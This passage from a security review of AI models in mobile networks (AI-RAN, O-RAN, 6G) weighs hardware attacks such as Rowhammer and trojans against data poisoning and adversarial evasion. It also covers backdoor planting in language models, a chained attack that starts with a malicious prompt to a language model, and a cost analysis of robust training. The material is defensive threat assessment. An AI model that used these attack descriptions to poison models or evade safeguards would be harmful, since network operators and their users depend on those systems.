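No malicious attack on an AI model through bit flips, fault injection or a hardware trojan appears to have been publicly reported. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence with its allegation about Nvidia's H20. None of the confirmed incidents at the other levels involved a model that controls a mobile network.

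The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence against hardware attacks than against data attacks. If a server crashes, an engineer may blame a faulty memory card and replace it without looking for an attacker, and a well-made trojan leaves nothing unusual in the logs. AI models have also controlled parts of live networks for only a short time, so attackers have had few targets.

### Attacked GPUs and installed GPUs

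The Rowhammer results are less urgent because base stations don't use the graphics cards that researchers have attacked. Nvidia lists L4 GPUs, RTX PRO GPUs and the Grace Blackwell 300 for commercial AI-RAN, while all the cards with published bit flips belong to the older Ampere generation.

Researchers have tested one of the three. The Mobile Network's *Nvidia launches compact AI-RAN solution for cell site installations* describes a base-station computer that contains an L4. In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues attacked 1 gigabyte of an L4's memory at every available intensity and found no bit flips. The same method produced more than 70,000 flips per gigabyte on each vulnerable card, so an L4 with a similar weakness would very probably have shown some.

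Evidence on the newer cards is less direct. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that cards with GDDR7, the memory type in the RTX PRO Blackwell cards, resisted the attacks that worked on GDDR6. But Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach paper notes that Nvidia's security notice suggests Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Some Blackwell cards can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated faults. According to the GPUThor paper, this should slow an attack that relies on detected errors, but not stop it.

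For now, bit flips are an unlikely way into the GPUs that operators are installing. An operator running an AI-RAN trial on an RTX A6000 or a similar workstation card cannot assume this.

### The case for protecting data and inputs first

A network has to accept measurements from devices its operator does not own. The operator can lock an equipment room, but it can't prevent customers from modifying their phones, and a hostile transmitter needs no connection to the network.

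Many hardware attacks also require access that would let the attacker do the same harm more simply. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a medical scan to make a diagnostic model miss a cancer. Anyone able to do that unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. Similarly, an intruder with administrator rights on a network controller has no need to flip bits.

Corrupted data can spread as widely as a hardware flaw. If an operator trains one model and installs it at 1,000 sites, a backdoor in the training data reaches all of them.

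A single phone supplies only a few inputs to a few decisions. In the APATE experiment, a cell rather than a phone sent the false figures that drew in extra phones. Planting a backdoor may take hundreds of poisoned records and some control over their labels. The attacks that anyone can carry out are therefore mostly small, while larger ones usually require a compromised cell, partner or supplier, or a large number of phones.

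Raff and colleagues go further and rate poisoning as unrealistic, with a probability close to zero. They argue, in part, that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. The later finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model weakens that argument.

One recommended defense is to sign each training example together with its label, so that any later edit is visible. This protects stored records well, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately disconnecting phones before the software signs the data.

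### The case for protecting hardware first

Protecting data and models depends partly on hardware, because every software check runs on a chip and its result is only as reliable as that chip. A checksum can confirm that the weights in main memory are correct, but the trojan built by Warnecke and colleagues replaces them after they leave that memory. An intruder who controls the host computer can make it report that a check succeeded without running it.

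A shared design also multiplies the damage. If 5,000 sites use the same GPU and its design contains a trojan, every site is affected, as are any spares from the same production line. An operator that can replace the hardware at 20 sites a day would need 250 working days to replace it all, but could probably replace a corrupted model with a clean copy at every site within hours.

A shared flaw doesn't automatically give an attacker access to every site at once. A Rowhammer attacker has to search each server's memory separately. A trojan triggered by a secret input needs someone to deliver that input to each site. A trojan triggered by a date or a counter doesn't need this delivery, so it is the more serious threat to a whole network.

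The argument for focusing on hardware attacks is strongest where an operator runs other people's programs on the same GPU as its radio software. An operator that doesn't share its GPUs can turn on secure boot and ECC at modest cost, and would probably benefit more from spending next on checks of its measurements and training data than on further hardware defenses.

### Chained attacks

An attacker does not have to stay at one level. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, distinguish four degrees of access:

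- remote use of a service
- administrator control of its software
- access to hardware measurements, for example by running a program beside the victim's
- physical access to the machine

In a chained attack, each step provides the access that the next one needs, so the attacker can start with very little.

Their example has four steps:

1. The attacker sends a language model a prompt containing malicious instructions.
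2. The model's response triggers a bug in a software library.
3. The bug causes repeated access to certain rows of memory, and Rowhammer flips bits in the neighbouring rows, which hold a model's weights.
4. The damaged model misclassifies an object and produces a wrong answer.

This is an untested illustration, and its third step is doubtful as described. Lin and colleagues needed carefully timed access patterns to get past the memory's protective circuits, and a bug that only repeats memory accesses would be unlikely to reproduce those patterns. A bug that let the attacker run their own program would be more useful.

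On an AI-RAN server, an attacker might first send a malicious video file that exploits a flaw in a customer's video-analysis program. The attacker's code could then use Rowhammer to take over the host and change the load figures that a handover model reads. This would be an attack on live inputs, carried out through the memory chips. The GPUThor experiments demonstrated the step from a GPU program to control of the host, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.

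Each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. If three independent steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

Cutting any one of these probabilities to a tenth cuts the overall probability to a tenth. An operator can therefore focus on whichever step is easiest to block, for example by keeping customers' programs off the radio GPU. The calculation is less reassuring if the attacker can retry failed steps unnoticed.

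*Toward a Unified Security and Privacy Framework for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Barua, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that protecting each technology separately will not be enough.

### A ranking of evasion methods for 6G

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, Sanon, Sant and Schotten try to separate serious threats to future mobile networks from theoretical ones. They sort 13 attack methods into four categories that Raff and colleagues proposed.

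| Category | Meaning | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Has a reasonable chance of success and does measurable harm | FGSM, JSMA, UAP, ATNs, GAP++ |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely unless the operator is negligent | DeepFool, DaST |
| Solvable | Practical, but existing defences can stop it | ZOO, UPSET, ANGRI, CG-ES |
| Impractical | Demands too much information or computing power | L-BFGS, advGAN |

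Nearly all of these are algorithms for finding a small change to an input that misleads a model. UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation. JSMA changes only the inputs that affect the answer most. ATNs and GAP++ train a second neural network to produce the changes.

Sanon and colleagues mark all five realistic methods in the ranking as white-box, meaning that the attacker needs full access to the model. Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe white-box attacks as the least practical kind. Using the same categories, Raff and colleagues instead rated evasion as impractical with full access and realistic without it.

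The reasons for individual ratings also conflict. Sanon and colleagues call DeepFool unrealistic because it requires model access and can't aim for a chosen answer. They say UAP has both limits too, but call it realistic because it is efficient and works broadly.

UAP may still deserve its rating, because an attacker can build the perturbation on a surrogate model. Raff and colleagues cite work in which attacks with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access. In Gajjar and colleagues' attack on the power-saving application, the gap was only about ten percentage points, though that attack had to change the inputs a lot.

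Sanon and colleagues ran no experiments. They acknowledge that few operators use such models and that real data is scarce, which makes the effects hard to judge. They mention untrusted hardware as a general danger but don't rank any chip attacks, so an operator can use their list to choose among evasion defences but not to judge whether evasion matters more than Rowhammer or a trojan.

### When a more robust model is worth using

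Training a model to resist altered inputs usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy loss an operator can accept. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs an attacker has altered, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error the attacker causes. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds.

Take 10,000 decisions by a model that is 95% accurate, with 1% of inputs altered. All 100 altered inputs cause errors, and the model also gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, which is 495. That makes 595 errors. A robust model that is equally accurate on both kinds of input makes 595 errors if its accuracy is 94.05%. Above that figure it is the better choice, and below it the normal model is. The general formula is

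break-even accuracy = A × (1 − p) × cₙ / [(1 − p) × cₙ + p × cₐ]

When the two costs are equal, this gives 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%, so the operator can give up less than one percentage point of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

The result changes greatly if attackers cause more expensive errors. If each one costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even accuracy is

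0.9405 / (0.99 + 1) = 47.3%

For a choice between two cells, that is worse than tossing a coin. Almost any usable robust model would then be worth having.

Both results depend on the assumption that the robust model is as accurate on altered inputs as on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues state a different assumption in their text, that every attack on the robust model fails, but their equation does not use it. Real defences usually perform worse than either assumption implies.

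Suppose instead that a robust model is 90% accurate on ordinary inputs and stops half the attacks. The table gives the total loss over 10,000 decisions, counting each ordinary error as 1.

| Altered inputs | Cost of an attacker's error | Normal model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 595 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,495 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 600 | 1,050 |

Even with expensive attacks, the robust model is worth using only if attackers alter more than about one input in 1,000. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating that share by carefully checking a random sample of decisions. If engineers check 3,000 decisions and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that the share is below one in 1,000. The check must be able to recognise an attack, for example by comparing a cell's reported load with its neighbours'.

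Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model also takes from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. That is impractical for a large model but may be manageable for a small handover model. They think the case for robust training is strongest where attackers can study the model closely, because they have a stolen copy or because it runs on customers' own devices. A model in a home router is an example of the second case.

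### What official documents put first

The O-RAN Alliance's threat document assigns each threat a severity and a likelihood, then combines the two into a risk rating. It is a technical report, so its guidance to operators and manufacturers is not binding. It takes its definition of risk from NIST, the US standards institute, and cites guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on securing machine learning.

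*O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* now gives more space to AI. ETSI's older edition (2025) has about one page on threats to machine-learning systems, while the O-RAN Alliance's newer version has about nine. The older edition also has separate parts on hardware resources, physical threats and the software layer that connects programs to accelerators. Neither edition presents data and hardware as competing priorities.

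*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) compares the Alliance's list of threats with 35 research papers that contain experiments or working attacks and defences. The table shows five of the components it examines.

| Component | Role | Threats listed | Papers with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-RT RIC | The faster controller, which runs xApps | 77 | 25 |
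| Non-RT RIC | The slower controller, which runs rApps | 75 | 1 |
| O-Cloud | The computers that host the network's software | 72 | 0 |
| O-DU | Real-time radio processing | 47 | 1 |
| O-RU | Sending and receiving radio signals | 43 | 1 |

Villa and colleagues attribute much of this imbalance to convenience. Free software and public testbeds exist for the faster controller, while a realistic O-Cloud is expensive to build. The large number of xApp experiments is therefore poor evidence that xApps are the weakest part of the network. The gap matters for AI-RAN because Nvidia's radio software uses a GPU to do the work of the O-DU, which researchers have barely tested.

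They recommend that researchers shift from adversarial examples to the O-DU and the network's internal connections. They advise governments to start with physical security and tamper-proofing for the O-DU and O-RU, because attacks there could cause the worst outages. This advice concerns radio equipment in general, not AI chips in particular.

The *Open RAN Security Report*, published on an Australian government website, also emphasises threats to data, listing AI model poisoning and privacy as its two open security challenges. By contrast, ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms gives priority to protecting the machine over the model, since it requires secure boot but not model checks.
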